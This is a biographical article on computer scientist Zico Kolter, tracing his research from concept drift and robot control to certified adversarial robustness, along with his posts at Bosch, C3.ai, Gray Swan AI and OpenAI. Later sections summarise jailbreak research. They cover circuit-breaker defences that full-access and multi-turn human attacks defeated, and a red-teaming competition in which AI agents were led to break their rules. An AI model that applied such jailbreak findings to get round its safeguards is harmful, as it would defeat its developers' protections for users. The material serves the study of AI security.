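# Zico Kolter's career, from Georgetown and Stanford to Carnegie Mellon and the OpenAI board

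## Education and first research at Georgetown, Stanford and MIT

Zico Kolter (in full, Jeremy Zico Kolter) is a computer scientist who works on machine learning and on the safety and security of AI systems. He heads the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, co-founded the AI security company Gray Swan AI, and chairs the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. His posts, in order:

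- Early 2000s: undergraduate in computer science, Georgetown University
- About 2005 to 2010: doctoral student, Stanford University
- 2010 to 2012: postdoctoral fellow, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)
- 2012 to the present: faculty member at Carnegie Mellon, and since June 2024 head of its Machine Learning Department
- Alongside the professorship: formerly chief data scientist at the software company C3.ai; now chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical advisor at Gray Swan AI
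- Since August 2024: member of OpenAI's board, and chair of its safety committee from later that year

Machine learning means building programs that use data to improve at a task instead of following hand-written rules. A neural network is a machine learning program built from layers of simple arithmetic units. Training sets the strength of the connections between these units. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns from text and produces text. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave correctly when someone chooses its input to make it fail.

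### Georgetown

Kolter began studying AI as a Georgetown freshman. In an Associated Press interview with O'Brien (2025), *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, he recalled that machine learning was then "an esoteric, niche area". It went by that name, he said, because "no one wanted to use the term AI", which people associated with an older field that had promised too much. He was recalling a period some twenty years earlier, but his early papers use the phrase "machine learning and data mining", which fits his account.

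In the acknowledgments of his doctoral thesis, *Learning and Control with Inaccurate Models* (2010), Kolter credits Mark Maloof, a Georgetown computer scientist and his undergraduate advisor, with first getting him interested in machine learning research. The two published on concept drift, a problem in which the right answer for the same input changes over time. For instance, the e-mails a professor considers important change near a conference deadline, so a program that sorts them has to adapt. Detecting credit card fraud involves the same problem.

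Their answer, which Kolter and Maloof, in *Dynamic Weighted Majority*, first presented in 2003, was to keep a changing group of predictors, or "experts", and let them vote. Kolter and Maloof (2007), in the journal version of *Dynamic Weighted Majority*, set out the full algorithm. It starts with a single expert of weight 1 and, for each new example, does the following:

1. Ask every expert for a label. If expert j is wrong, shrink its weight: w_j ← β × w_j, where β is typically 0.5.
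2. Add up the weights behind each label. The label with the largest total is the group's prediction.
3. Divide all weights by the largest one, so that the top weight is again 1, and drop any expert whose weight is below a threshold (0.01 in the main tests).
4. If the group's prediction was wrong, add a new expert with weight 1.
5. Train every expert on the example.

Suppose three experts, A, B and C, are sorting that professor's mail with weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.5. A message about a deadline arrives, and the right label is now "important". A and B label it unimportant, based on last month's mail, while C labels it correctly. The algorithm halves A's weight to 0.5 and B's to 0.2. "Unimportant" still has a total weight of 0.7 against 0.5 for "important", so the group errs. Dividing by the largest weight gives A 1, B 0.4 and C 1, and a fourth expert, D, is added with weight 1 because the group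 was wrong. All four then train on the message. If a similar message arrives and only A and B mislabel it, their weights are halved again and "important" wins by 2 to 0.7. B, back down at 0.2, would need five more mistakes in a row to fall below 0.01 and be removed. That may never happen, since B also keeps training on the new mail.

On a standard benchmark for drift, the correct rule changed twice over 120 examples, from "red and small" to "green or circular" to "medium or large". By the end of each 40-example stretch, the algorithm was almost as accurate as a learner that started afresh at every change, which is about the best possible result. An ordinary learner that never forgot did worst. On 26 data sets without drift, the algorithm performed about as well overall as a single predictor. It had no mathematical guarantee, but in 2005 Kolter and Maloof proved that a variant called AddExp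 performs almost as well as its best single expert. AddExp gives a new expert a fixed fraction of the group's total weight rather than a weight of 1.

The other Georgetown project was closer to Kolter's later interest in security. In *Learning to Detect and Classify Malicious Executables in the Wild*, Kolter and Maloof (2006) collected 1,971 harmless programs and 1,651 malicious ones and broke each into short overlapping runs of bytes, which produced more than 255 million distinct sequences. They kept the sequences most useful for prediction and compared several learning methods. The best was boosted decision trees, which builds a series of trees of yes-or-no questions, each giving more weight to the cases earlier trees got wrong. Kolter and Maloof (2004) reported a score of 0.996 for this method in the earlier conference version, *Learning to detect malicious executables in the wild*, where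 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random malicious program as more suspicious than a random harmless one.

The more telling test used 291 malicious programs discovered after the original collection. With the detector set to accept false alarms on 5% of harmless programs, Kolter and Maloof caught 98% of the malicious ones. That is a strong result for programs the detector had never seen, but a 5% false-alarm rate would be a problem in practice, because a computer with 2,000 harmless programs would produce about 100 false alarms. The test also did not measure adversarial robustness in the sense above, because presumably nobody had written the new programs to evade this particular detector.

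Kolter earned a bachelor of science in computer science at Georgetown, according to Carnegie Mellon University's profile page, *Zico Kolter*, which gives no year. He probably graduated between 2003 and 2005, because the 2003 paper places him at Georgetown and in his August 2010 thesis acknowledgments he looks back on five years at Stanford.

### Stanford

By the time of his Stanford thesis, Kolter's research had moved from sorting data to controlling machines. Stanford's catalogue confirms the thesis title, *Learning and control with inaccurate models*, and the year, 2010. It lists Andrew Ng as primary advisor and Daphne Koller and Sebastian Thrun as further advisors.

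A common way to control a robot starts with a dynamics model, a function f that predicts the robot's next state from its current state s and command u: s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t)). An engineer adds a cost function that scores how bad each state is, and an algorithm looks for the policy, or rule for choosing commands, with the lowest expected total cost. Kolter observed that when this method fails on tasks like his, the fault is nearly always in the model, so a policy that does very well in the model does poorly in the real world.

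Engineers already had two main responses to an inaccurate model. They could collect more data and improve the model, but this helps little when the errors come from something no sensor measures. Or they could look for a policy that works under every plausible model, which tends to be conservative and not the best under any of them. Kolter instead assumed that the model would not get any better and asked how to perform well on the one real machine anyway.

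One of the thesis's three algorithms requires only the direction in which each important command pushes the machine, not how far. For a car, it is enough to specify that steering left takes it left. With only this kind of information, a radio-controlled car learned to follow a set course after about 20 seconds of practice.

Much of the work centred on LittleDog, a four-legged robot weighing about 3 kilograms, with legs 15 centimetres long. Boston Dynamics built it for Learning Locomotion, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. Six teams received identical robots and competed on software alone. Looseness in the gears and sliding feet made LittleDog very hard to simulate, so the Stanford team designed its software to handle failures. The software planned a rough route, then individual footsteps, then the motion of the legs and body, and it could replan that motion within milliseconds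 when the robot slipped.

The planner also needed information about which ground was safe to step on. The team trained it instead of specifying this by hand. A person drew one route across a practice terrain and corrected 20 bad footsteps, which took about ten minutes. The robot then crossed a harder terrain that it could not cross without this training.

DARPA ran its official tests on terrains that the teams had barely been able to try. The program's second phase required a speed of 4.2 centimetres per second over obstacles 7.8 centimetres high, and the Stanford robot averaged 6.3, the fastest of the six. The third phase required 7.2 centimetres per second over 10.8-centimetre obstacles. Stanford came second on average speed, and its robot finished every run on the six standard terrains, but it fell short of the required speed on three of them (logs, steps and sloped rocks). Other teams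 met that speed on more terrains. In these tests, the Stanford robot relied on motion-capture cameras around it and a scanned map of the ground. A prototype with only an onboard camera crossed one of the difficult terrains, but more slowly and less reliably.

The thesis's most eye-catching demonstration used a full-sized car, Junior, Stanford's entry in DARPA's 2007 race for driverless vehicles. In *Autonomous car learns to powerslide into parking spot*, written for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Romero described how the car reversed at up to 25 miles per hour, braked hard, turned the wheel and skidded through 180 degrees into a space between traffic cones.

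Kolter's team had a model of normal driving, built from about two minutes of data, and a recording of a human driver putting the car into a slide without aiming at a target. Neither was enough alone. When the car replayed the driver's commands, small errors built up during the run-up and it slid into the cones. When it used the driving model to correct itself throughout, it reversed accurately but went wrong once the tyres began to skid, because the model was inaccurate there and produced the wrong corrections.

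The solution was to combine two predictions of what the car would do next and weight each by how reliable it was at that moment. If f₁ is the driving model's prediction, with error variance v₁, and f₂ is the prediction that the car will keep roughly to the recorded path, with variance v₂, the combined prediction is

f = (f₁/v₁ + f₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂).

If the driving model's variance rises to 9 during the skid while the recording's stays at 1, the driving model gets a tenth of the weight and the recording nine tenths. The recording's prediction also assumes that small changes to the commands make no difference, so corrections have no predicted benefit and the controller mostly replays what the driver did. During the run-up, the driving model is accurate and gets most of the weight, so the car steers normally. In the runs that Kolter plotted, the car stopped about two feet from the target.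 The method needs a recording of a suitable manoeuvre because it cannot invent a new one for conditions that it models badly.

### MIT

Kolter was at MIT from 2010 to 2012 on a US National Science Foundation fellowship; Carnegie Mellon and SCAI's conference biography, *Zico Kolter* (2025), both give those dates. His research was now on household electricity, an interest that began in his last months at Stanford and continued at Carnegie Mellon.

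A home's electricity meter records only the total power in use. Energy disaggregation is the task of working out from that total how much each appliance is drawing, in the hope that people who can see what their dryer costs them will use it less. Kolter, Batra and Ng (2010) made a first attempt in *Energy Disaggregation via Discriminative Sparse Coding*, but their data had only hourly readings and they did not have permission to publish it, so other researchers could not directly compare methods on it.

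Kolter and Johnson (2011) set out to fix that with a public data set, the Reference Energy Disaggregation Data Set (*REDD*). By June 2011 they had 268 monitors in 10 Boston-area homes and 119 days of recordings across all the homes, more than a terabyte in total. They sampled the current entering each home 15,000 times a second and separately metered individual circuits and some plugs, so researchers could check a program's estimates against what the appliances had used. Because power data can reveal when a home is empty, they released only past recordings and left out anything that identified the household.

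They also published a baseline for others to beat. It treats each appliance as a hidden Markov model, which is always in one of a few states, such as off, low or high. The appliance draws a typical amount of power in each state and switches between states with certain probabilities. The meter shows only the combined power of all the appliances. Twenty devices with four states each have about a trillion possible combinations at every instant, so the program has to search by sampling. It assigned 64.5% of the energy correctly in homes whose appliances it had trained on and 47.7% in homes it had not, compared with 25.9% for a simple guess based on average use. Errors partly cancel out over longer periods, and the two-week totals for one unfamiliar home were 82% correct, which may be accurate enough for a household.

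Kolter and Tommi Jaakkola, a machine learning researcher at MIT, found a much better way to search. They presented it in *Approximate Inference in Additive Factorial HMMs with Application to Energy Disaggregation* (2012) at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. Their method relies on the fact that two appliances almost never switch at the same instant. They proved that the chance of two switching between readings shrinks at least in proportion to the time between those readings. So if the meter jumps by 1,500 watts, the program can look for the one appliance that makes a jump of that size instead of considering every combination.

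One misread jump throws off every later estimate, so the method also requires the appliances' estimated power to add up to roughly the metered total. It leaves an "unassigned" share for devices it has no model of. Kolter and Jaakkola formulated this as a convex optimization problem, so the search cannot get stuck on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, as earlier methods often did.

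They tested it on two weeks of data from a single home. The program had no list of appliances and had to find recurring patterns by itself. Of the energy it attributed to a circuit, 87.2% belonged there, and it correctly accounted for 60.3% of the energy on the circuits tested, compared with 35.5% and 45.1% for a standard older method. Results varied widely between circuits. For the washer-dryer and the microwave, 98.8% and 97.5% of the attributed energy was correct, but the program found less than 1% of what the electronics circuit used. It had trouble distinguishing appliances with similar patterns and could learn only those that run for fairly short periods. Kolter and Jaakkola won the AISTATS test-of-time award for this paper in 2022.

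## Carnegie Mellon, from assistant professor to department head

Kolter went from MIT to Carnegie Mellon's Computer Science Department as an assistant professor, almost certainly in 2012. Carnegie Mellon wrote in its June 2024 announcement of his new post that he had joined its School of Computer Science 11 years earlier, which points to 2013. Its undated profile of Kolter lists 12 years there, after a fellowship at MIT that ended in 2012. A start in the second half of 2012 fits both, because by June 2024 he would have completed 11 years but not yet 12.

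Kolter was still an assistant professor when the university added a 2017 paper to his earlier staff page. He was an associate professor in June 2024 and a full professor by April 2025, the date of SCAI's biography. None of these pages gives the date of either promotion, and the university's profile still lists him as "Associate Professor" in its headline but as professor in its text.

At first Kolter worked mainly on energy. His staff page from those years describes research on computing for sustainable energy, and *Courses*, his list of classes he has taught, includes one on the smart grid from autumn 2013. Running a power grid is largely an optimization problem, in which operators must meet demand at the lowest cost without exceeding the limits of the generators and lines. An ordinary neural network has no built-in way to keep its outputs within such limits.

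*OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) built optimization into the network itself. An ordinary layer applies a simple formula to the previous layer's output, while an OptNet layer outputs the solution z of a small problem: minimize ½zᵀQz + qᵀz subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h. Training adjusts the matrices, so the network can learn the constraints from examples. This requires knowing how the solution changes when the matrices change slightly, which Amos and Kolter worked out by differentiating the equations that any optimal solution must satisfy. Their main demonstration was Sudoku on a 4-by-4 grid. Computers solve Sudoku easily when given the rules, so the aim was to learn the rules from 9,000 solved puzzles, with another 1,000 for testing. The OptNet network learned most of them within three passes through the data, while a conventional ten-layer network overfitted the training puzzles and did much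 worse on new ones. Solving time grows with the cube of the problem's size, and the practical limit was about 1,000 variables.

Kolter's next major subject, adversarial robustness, used much of the same mathematics. He gave tutorials at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, on adversarial robustness in 2018 and on OptNet-style layers in 2020. On Bosch's website, Kolter described the question as how to build systems "that we can truly trust and rely on in complex and novel environments". By August 2024, the university's announcement *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* described his work as mainly about AI safety, alignment and robustness.

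Kolter's website lists, without years, a Young Faculty Award from DARPA, a Sloan Fellowship, and best paper awards at conferences on machine learning, AI, data mining and power engineering.

### How a tiny change fools a classifier

An image classifier turns pixel values into a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose the right class's lead over its nearest rival is a weighted sum of the pixels. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. If every weight has size 0.05, shifting each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that reduces the lead cuts it by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, typically changing the lead by only about 0.14. A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still fail when an attacker chooses the directions. Over a small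 enough region, a neural network behaves much like a weighted sum, and an attacker who has the network can calculate which directions to use.

An ordinary network that Eric Wong and Kolter trained misread 1.07% of MNIST's test digits. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1, a simple one-step attack raised the error rate to 50.01%, and a repeated version raised it to 81.68%.

Researchers had proposed many defences, and attackers kept breaking them. Several defences in papers for one 2018 conference were broken before the reviewers had finished. Testing a defence against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to an input below a stated size can alter the model's answer, so it rules out even unknown attacks within that limit.

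### Convex relaxation

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained networks that come with such a guarantee. They presented the method at the machine learning conference ICML in 2018. It works as follows:

1. Each unit in the network outputs its input if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. These kinks give the set of outputs that an attacker can reach an awkward shape, and searching it exactly takes too long for all but small networks.
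2. For each unit, calculate the lowest and highest input, l and u, that the permitted pixel changes could produce. If that range includes 0, replace the kink with a triangle: every output between the kink and a straight line joining its two ends. For a range of −1 to 3, an input of 0 may now give any output from 0 to 0.75, though the real unit would output 0.
3. The triangles make the set of reachable outputs larger but convex, which makes it much easier to search. Find the point in it where the right class does worst against each rival. If the right class still wins, no permitted change to the image can defeat it, because every real outcome lies inside the larger set.
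4. Finding that point exactly means solving a linear program with a variable for every unit, which is too slow to repeat for every image. But every linear program has a partner problem, its dual, and any valid solution to the dual gives a safe bound on the original. Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution.
5. Train the network to do well on this worst-case bound as well as on the images themselves.

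The resulting network misread 1.80% of unaltered digits. Under any attack that changes each pixel by no more than 0.1, it provably misreads at most 5.82%. The strongest attack Wong and Kolter tried raised the error rate to 4.11%, so the true worst case is between 4.11% and 5.82%. A concurrent method by Raghunathan and colleagues, which handled only two-layer networks, guaranteed an error rate of at most 35%.

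Carnegie Mellon credits Kolter with the first methods for creating deep learning models with guaranteed robustness. The claim seems roughly fair for methods of training networks with several layers, though others had already verified small networks exactly.

The guarantee made networks less accurate on unaltered images and required more computation. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures, the error on unaltered images rose from 9.36% to 21.73%, and the guaranteed limit was 34.53%. Training the digit network took about five hours on one graphics processor, between a hundred and a thousand times the usual computation. For ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, Wong and Kolter called the calculation "completely infeasible". Kolter's DARPA award supported this work.

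### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reached ImageNet by ignoring the network's internal workings. They took any classifier f and built a second classifier, g, around it. To classify an image x, g makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

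The last part means that the noise on each pixel value is independent and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A small adversarial change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the votes.

Suppose that f picks the top class for a share pA of the noisy copies and the runner-up for a share pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's answer stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

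R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

If f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a dog photograph "dog" and 10% "wolf", with noise of σ = 0.5, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. For any change to the photograph shorter than this, g still labels it "dog". A change of length 0.64 could alter a single pixel value by 0.64, 100 values by 0.064 each, or all of the roughly 150,000 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by less than 0.002 each. If f had labelled 99% of the copies "dog", the radius would have been 1.16.

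The proof uses the worst classifier that would still label 90% of the copies "dog", which has a flat boundary between the two classes, at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance d towards the boundary cuts the share of "dog" votes to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. At d = 0.4 the share is about 68%, and at 0.64 it reaches 50%, where "dog" loses its majority. Every other classifier that starts at 90% keeps at least as large a share. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the vote shares alone. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used smoothing to certify an ImageNet classifier, and Li and colleagues had improved the guarantee, but both had proved smaller radii than the method can guarantee.

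There is no way to calculate pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a value that pA almost certainly exceeds, then set pB to 1 minus that value. This leaves up to a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is wrong, whereas Wong and Kolter's guarantee is absolute. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, though a plain prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. Sampling also limits the radius. With σ = 0.5, the method can certify a radius of only a little under 2, even if all 100,000 copies agree.

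The network also has to classify noisy images well, so they added the same kind of noise to its training images. They then certified 500 ImageNet photographs, with these results at the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified at this radius | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
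| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Random guessing would score 0.1%. More noise allows larger radii but destroys detail that the network needs, so accuracy on ordinary photographs falls.

A certificate for 0.64 gives no protection against a change of length 0.7. Many changes that look harmless to a person are far longer. Rotating or shifting a photograph usually produces one, and Wong and Kolter cite a study in which specially made glasses fooled face recognition software. The certified answer may also be wrong, because the theorem guarantees only that it will not change. An attacker can still push the vote close to a tie, which makes the system decline to answer. The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with the training data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) addresses part of that problem by generalizing smoothing beyond pixel noise, so that it can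 also protect against false training labels.

The gap is bigger for language models, because an attacker can add a whole sentence to a prompt, and a guarantee about small changes to pixel values does not cover that. Kolter's group continued to work on verifying neural networks, and Kolter's publication list includes a 2022 paper on calculating how sharply a network's output can change near a given input. But the group's main safety paper of 2025, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), offers no certificate for language models, only measured rates of successful attack. *Safety Pretraining* also states that slight changes to a prompt can make even the best-aligned models behave unsafely. In Kolter's own research, at least, certified robustness in 2025 and 2026 still applies to inputs such as images and has not become a way to secure chatbots.

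### Head of the Machine Learning Department

Kolter became the sixth head of the Machine Learning Department on 15 June 2024. Carnegie Mellon founded the department in 2006 and describes it as the world's first of its kind. Tom Mitchell, its first head, led the search committee. Kolter succeeded Roni Rosenfeld, who stepped down to concentrate on the Delphi Group, a team that forecasts epidemics. Rosenfeld had taken over from Manuela Veloso in July 2018, as Cribbs reported in *Carnegie Mellon Names Rosenfeld Head of Machine Learning Department* (2018).

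In the university's announcement, Kolter said he wanted the department's people to have "the access to the models, data and compute that they need" to have the influence on the field that he thought they ought to have. He noted that advances in machine learning can reach products within a few months, while research in other sciences typically takes 10 or 20 years. He also stressed the question of how training data and design choices shape what a model does, and said researchers often do not know what data went into the models they use.

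Outsiders cannot easily judge how much progress he has made on access to computing. The question about data is easier to follow because it is the subject of *Safety Pretraining*, a paper on which Kolter is the last of nine authors.

Developers usually train a language model on a huge amount of web text first and teach it to refuse harmful requests afterwards. Maini and colleagues argued that the second stage hides what the model learned in the first without removing it. They therefore changed the web text. They used two automatic classifiers to score passages for harm from 0 to 5, keeping the higher score, and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) on different versions of the data. All the models then had the usual safety training, followed by a round of training on school mathematics problems, which has nothing to do with safety but is known to weaken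 refusals. The share of harmful requests that succeeded after all this was:

- 38.8% with the original web text
- 43.8% with only the passages that scored 0
- 33.6% after adding passages that scored 1 to 3, rewritten to give context (one turns the caption of a lynching postcard into a parent's explanation to a child)
- 25.1% after also turning the worst passages, those scoring 4 or 5, into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why
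- 20.0% after also adding articles that draw moral lessons from the same material
- 8.4% with the full method, which also inserts a warning tag throughout harmful passages

The second figure is surprising because removing harmful text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model not trained on such text does not learn how to respond to it. Timing also mattered, as about 30% of harmful requests succeeded when they introduced the tags only in the later training. The tags also help while the model is generating text, since software can discard the half of the possible continuations that are most likely to lead to a tag.

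The result is worth taking seriously because all the models had refused almost everything before the mathematics training, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the difference between them. But the models were small. The requests also came from fixed public test sets, so 8.4% may be too optimistic for an attacker who studies this particular model and adapts.

Studies disagree on whether this training makes models less useful. Maini and colleagues reported no loss on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Their paper is inconsistent about whether the model refuses too many harmless requests, with a modest effect mentioned in the introduction but none found in the results section. The follow-up study *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) confirms that safety from this kind of training largely survives later fine-tuning, but finds the models less capable in general than ones that had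 only the usual safety training. It also calls the method too expensive to repeat for every new model, and proposes using a small model trained this way to teach others.

Kolter also has a grant to study why attacks transfer, that is, why a prompt designed to break one language model often breaks others too. The grant comes from a Schmidt Sciences programme now called Science of Trustworthy AI, which was called AI Safety Science in 2025. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, put $10 million into the whole programme, but Kolter's award page doesn't list the size of his grant. The plan is to train language models that differ in ways that might affect transfer, then measure how well attacks carry over between them. If attacks transferred more easily between models with similar training data, for instance, that would suggest the weakness comes from the data.

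## Industry posts at C3.ai, Bosch and Gray Swan AI

Kolter has held company posts alongside his professorship for most of his time at Carnegie Mellon. He took the first in 2014, two years after joining the faculty, as chief data scientist at C3.ai, a Californian company that sells software for analysing industrial data.

### C3.ai

The job was close to his research on household electricity. Energy companies lose money when customers tamper with their meters or billing errors go unnoticed, which the industry calls non-technical loss. *Systems and methods for utilizing machine learning to identify non-technical loss* (Siebel, Abbo and colleagues, 2019) is a patent on a way to find these losses, and Kolter is one of its nine inventors. C3.ai filed the application in September 2014. The program searches meter signals and other records for patterns that tend to accompany theft or error, so that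 a utility knows which cases to investigate first.

The company's announcement, *C3.ai Awarded US Patent for Machine Learning* (2019), cites an estimate that such losses cost utilities $96 billion a year. It names the energy company Enel as a user, with a goal of doubling the unbilled energy it recovers, but gives no figure for what Enel achieved.

By 2017 Kolter was also speaking at conferences about the company's other uses of neural networks, such as predicting failures in power grids and oil wells. It is unclear how much of this he built himself or when he left the company. He may have left as early as 2018, when he joined Bosch, and OpenAI (2024) listed the post as a former one.

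### Bosch

In June 2018 the German engineering company Bosch announced a research lab in Pittsburgh and hired Kolter as chief scientist for AI. The lab was the fourth site of the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, which Bosch had founded in early 2017 to bring machine learning into its products and factories. According to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Partners with Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence To Accelerate AI Research* (2018), Kolter would direct the research that Bosch sponsored at the university and contribute to Bosch's own research worldwide. Bosch planned to have up to 20 AI specialists in Pittsburgh by the end of 2019 and promised the university more than $8 million through 2023.

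Kolter kept his full-time university job. In a biography from his time as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, he wrote that the Bosch center funded "much of the research in my group". He therefore worked for Bosch while it funded his group, an arrangement that both institutions announced.

One project applied his work on certified robustness (mathematical guarantees about a model's worst-case behaviour) to car engines. An engine runs better if its computer knows how much fuel each injection delivers, and a virtual sensor is a program that can estimate this amount from other measurements. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020), Wong, Kolter and Bosch engineers adapted the convex relaxation method to one of these programs. Its output is a number instead of a label, so the guarantee is a limit on how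 wrong the estimate can be under any sensor noise within a specified range.

The team acknowledged that nobody is likely to attack a fuel injector, and instead used the worst case as an engineering specification. Their model had a relative error of 3% on test data and a guaranteed maximum of 10.69% at two injection levels, 0.6 and 1.0 on a normalized scale. When the true quantity is 1.0, for instance, the estimate must fall between about 0.89 and 1.11. The team obtained this guarantee by tuning the training to a limited set of output levels. The result doesn't show that Bosch put the model into production cars.

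ThinkND's *Meet the Speaker* (2024), a lecture-series biography, lists Kolter as Bosch's chief scientist of AI research, while OpenAI listed him in August 2024 as "Chief Expert". It is unclear whether his duties changed with the title. He had left Bosch by January 2026, when Qualcomm sent its shareholders the *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), which describes the post as a former one. Biographies that list it as current are out of date.

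### Gray Swan AI

Before he helped found Gray Swan AI to defend language models, Kolter co-authored a 2023 study that found an automated method could defeat the safeguards of leading models. His co-founders include Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon colleague and the company's chief executive, and Andy Zou, a Carnegie Mellon doctoral student. *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024) also names Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as a co-founder, though the company has described him as an advisor.

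Gray Swan launched publicly on a Tuesday in the summer of 2024, probably 16 July. Gorrell's article gives the day as Tuesday, but copies of it are dated either 19 June or 19 July. The July date is more likely because the company responded to the criticism on 25 July.

Much of the business is red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, in order to fix the faults. As Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, describes them, its products are:

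- Arena, a continuous public competition in which more than 15,000 people attack AI models. It has produced over a million records of attacks.
- Shade, which automatically tests a customer's AI system before release.
- Cygnal, which monitors a system in use and blocks behaviour that breaks the customer's rules.

The company uses the Arena records to train the models behind Shade and Cygnal. It had over 20 customers in May 2026, when it raised $40 million in a round led by the venture capital firms Wing and Madrona. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* reports that annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold over two quarters, but it gives no starting figure, so the business could still be small.

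Kolter is now chief scientist and co-founder of Gray Swan, the title the company used when it introduced him in May 2026. He was "Chief Technical Advisor" in OpenAI's August 2024 announcement and still had that title in September 2025. His new title appears in Qualcomm's proxy statement, so it changed between September 2025 and January 2026. Neither Gray Swan nor Qualcomm has explained whether he now does more for Gray Swan.

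### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues, including Kolter, Fredrikson and Hendrycks, proposed a defence that works on a model's internal activity. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but attackers look for requests it fails to refuse. The team wanted to interrupt the harmful answer itself, so that the defence would not depend on recognizing the attack.

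As a language model writes, each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Call this list h_old in the original model and h_new in the model under training. The method trains on two kinds of text:

1. On harmful text, it penalizes max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)). The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction: 1 if they match and 0 if they are at right angles. This pushes the model away from the internal state that it would need to continue.
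2. On ordinary text, it penalizes the distance ‖h_old − h_new‖, so that the model keeps its normal abilities.

Suppose the internal state is just two numbers, originally (1, 0). A new state of (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.8 with the original and still gets a large penalty on harmful text, while (0, 1) has a cosine of 0 and gets none. Training starts with all the weight on the first penalty and gradually shifts some of it to the second. When the finished model begins to produce something harmful, its internal state moves away from the original and the answer tends to become nonsense.

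The team tested two small open models against a range of attacks. The average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for a Llama model, while scores on standard tests of ability fell by less than 1%. These results cover only the attacks tested and do not guarantee protection against others.

Stronger attacks soon did much better. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reached a 100% success rate with an attack that requires full access to the model, which a company can prevent by keeping the model on its own servers. The results in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) are harder to dismiss. Skilled people who could hold a whole conversation with the model succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences, including circuit breakers, that had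 single-digit attack success rates in automated tests. Circuit breakers make attacks harder, but they did not achieve the original aim of a defence that works against any attack.

### The 2025 red-teaming competition

Gray Swan's competitions let it test models against people who adapt their attacks. In March and April 2025 it ran one on AI agents, which are language models that can act for a user, for instance by reading files or making purchases. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which Kolter co-authored, reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios, and that more than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded.

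That is only about 3.3% of attempts, but an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one success about 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but in a follow-up test of 19 models, nearly all broke their rules on most tasks within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger or more capable models were not reliably safer. The tested models are now well over a year old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

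### Qualcomm

Kolter also sits on the board of Qualcomm, which designs chips for phones and other devices. The company appointed him in September 2025 and put him on its Governance Committee (Qualcomm, 2025). Shareholders first voted on his seat at the annual meeting on 17 March 2026 and elected him with 99.2% in favour, with about 745 million votes for him and 6 million withheld (Qualcomm, 2026). He also advises the bank BNY.

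The company's biography of Kolter also supplies dates missing from Carnegie Mellon's pages. It dates his start at the university to August 2012 and his promotion to associate professor to July 2018. It lists him as professor and department head from July 2024, a few weeks after the date the university gave.

### The conflict-of-interest question

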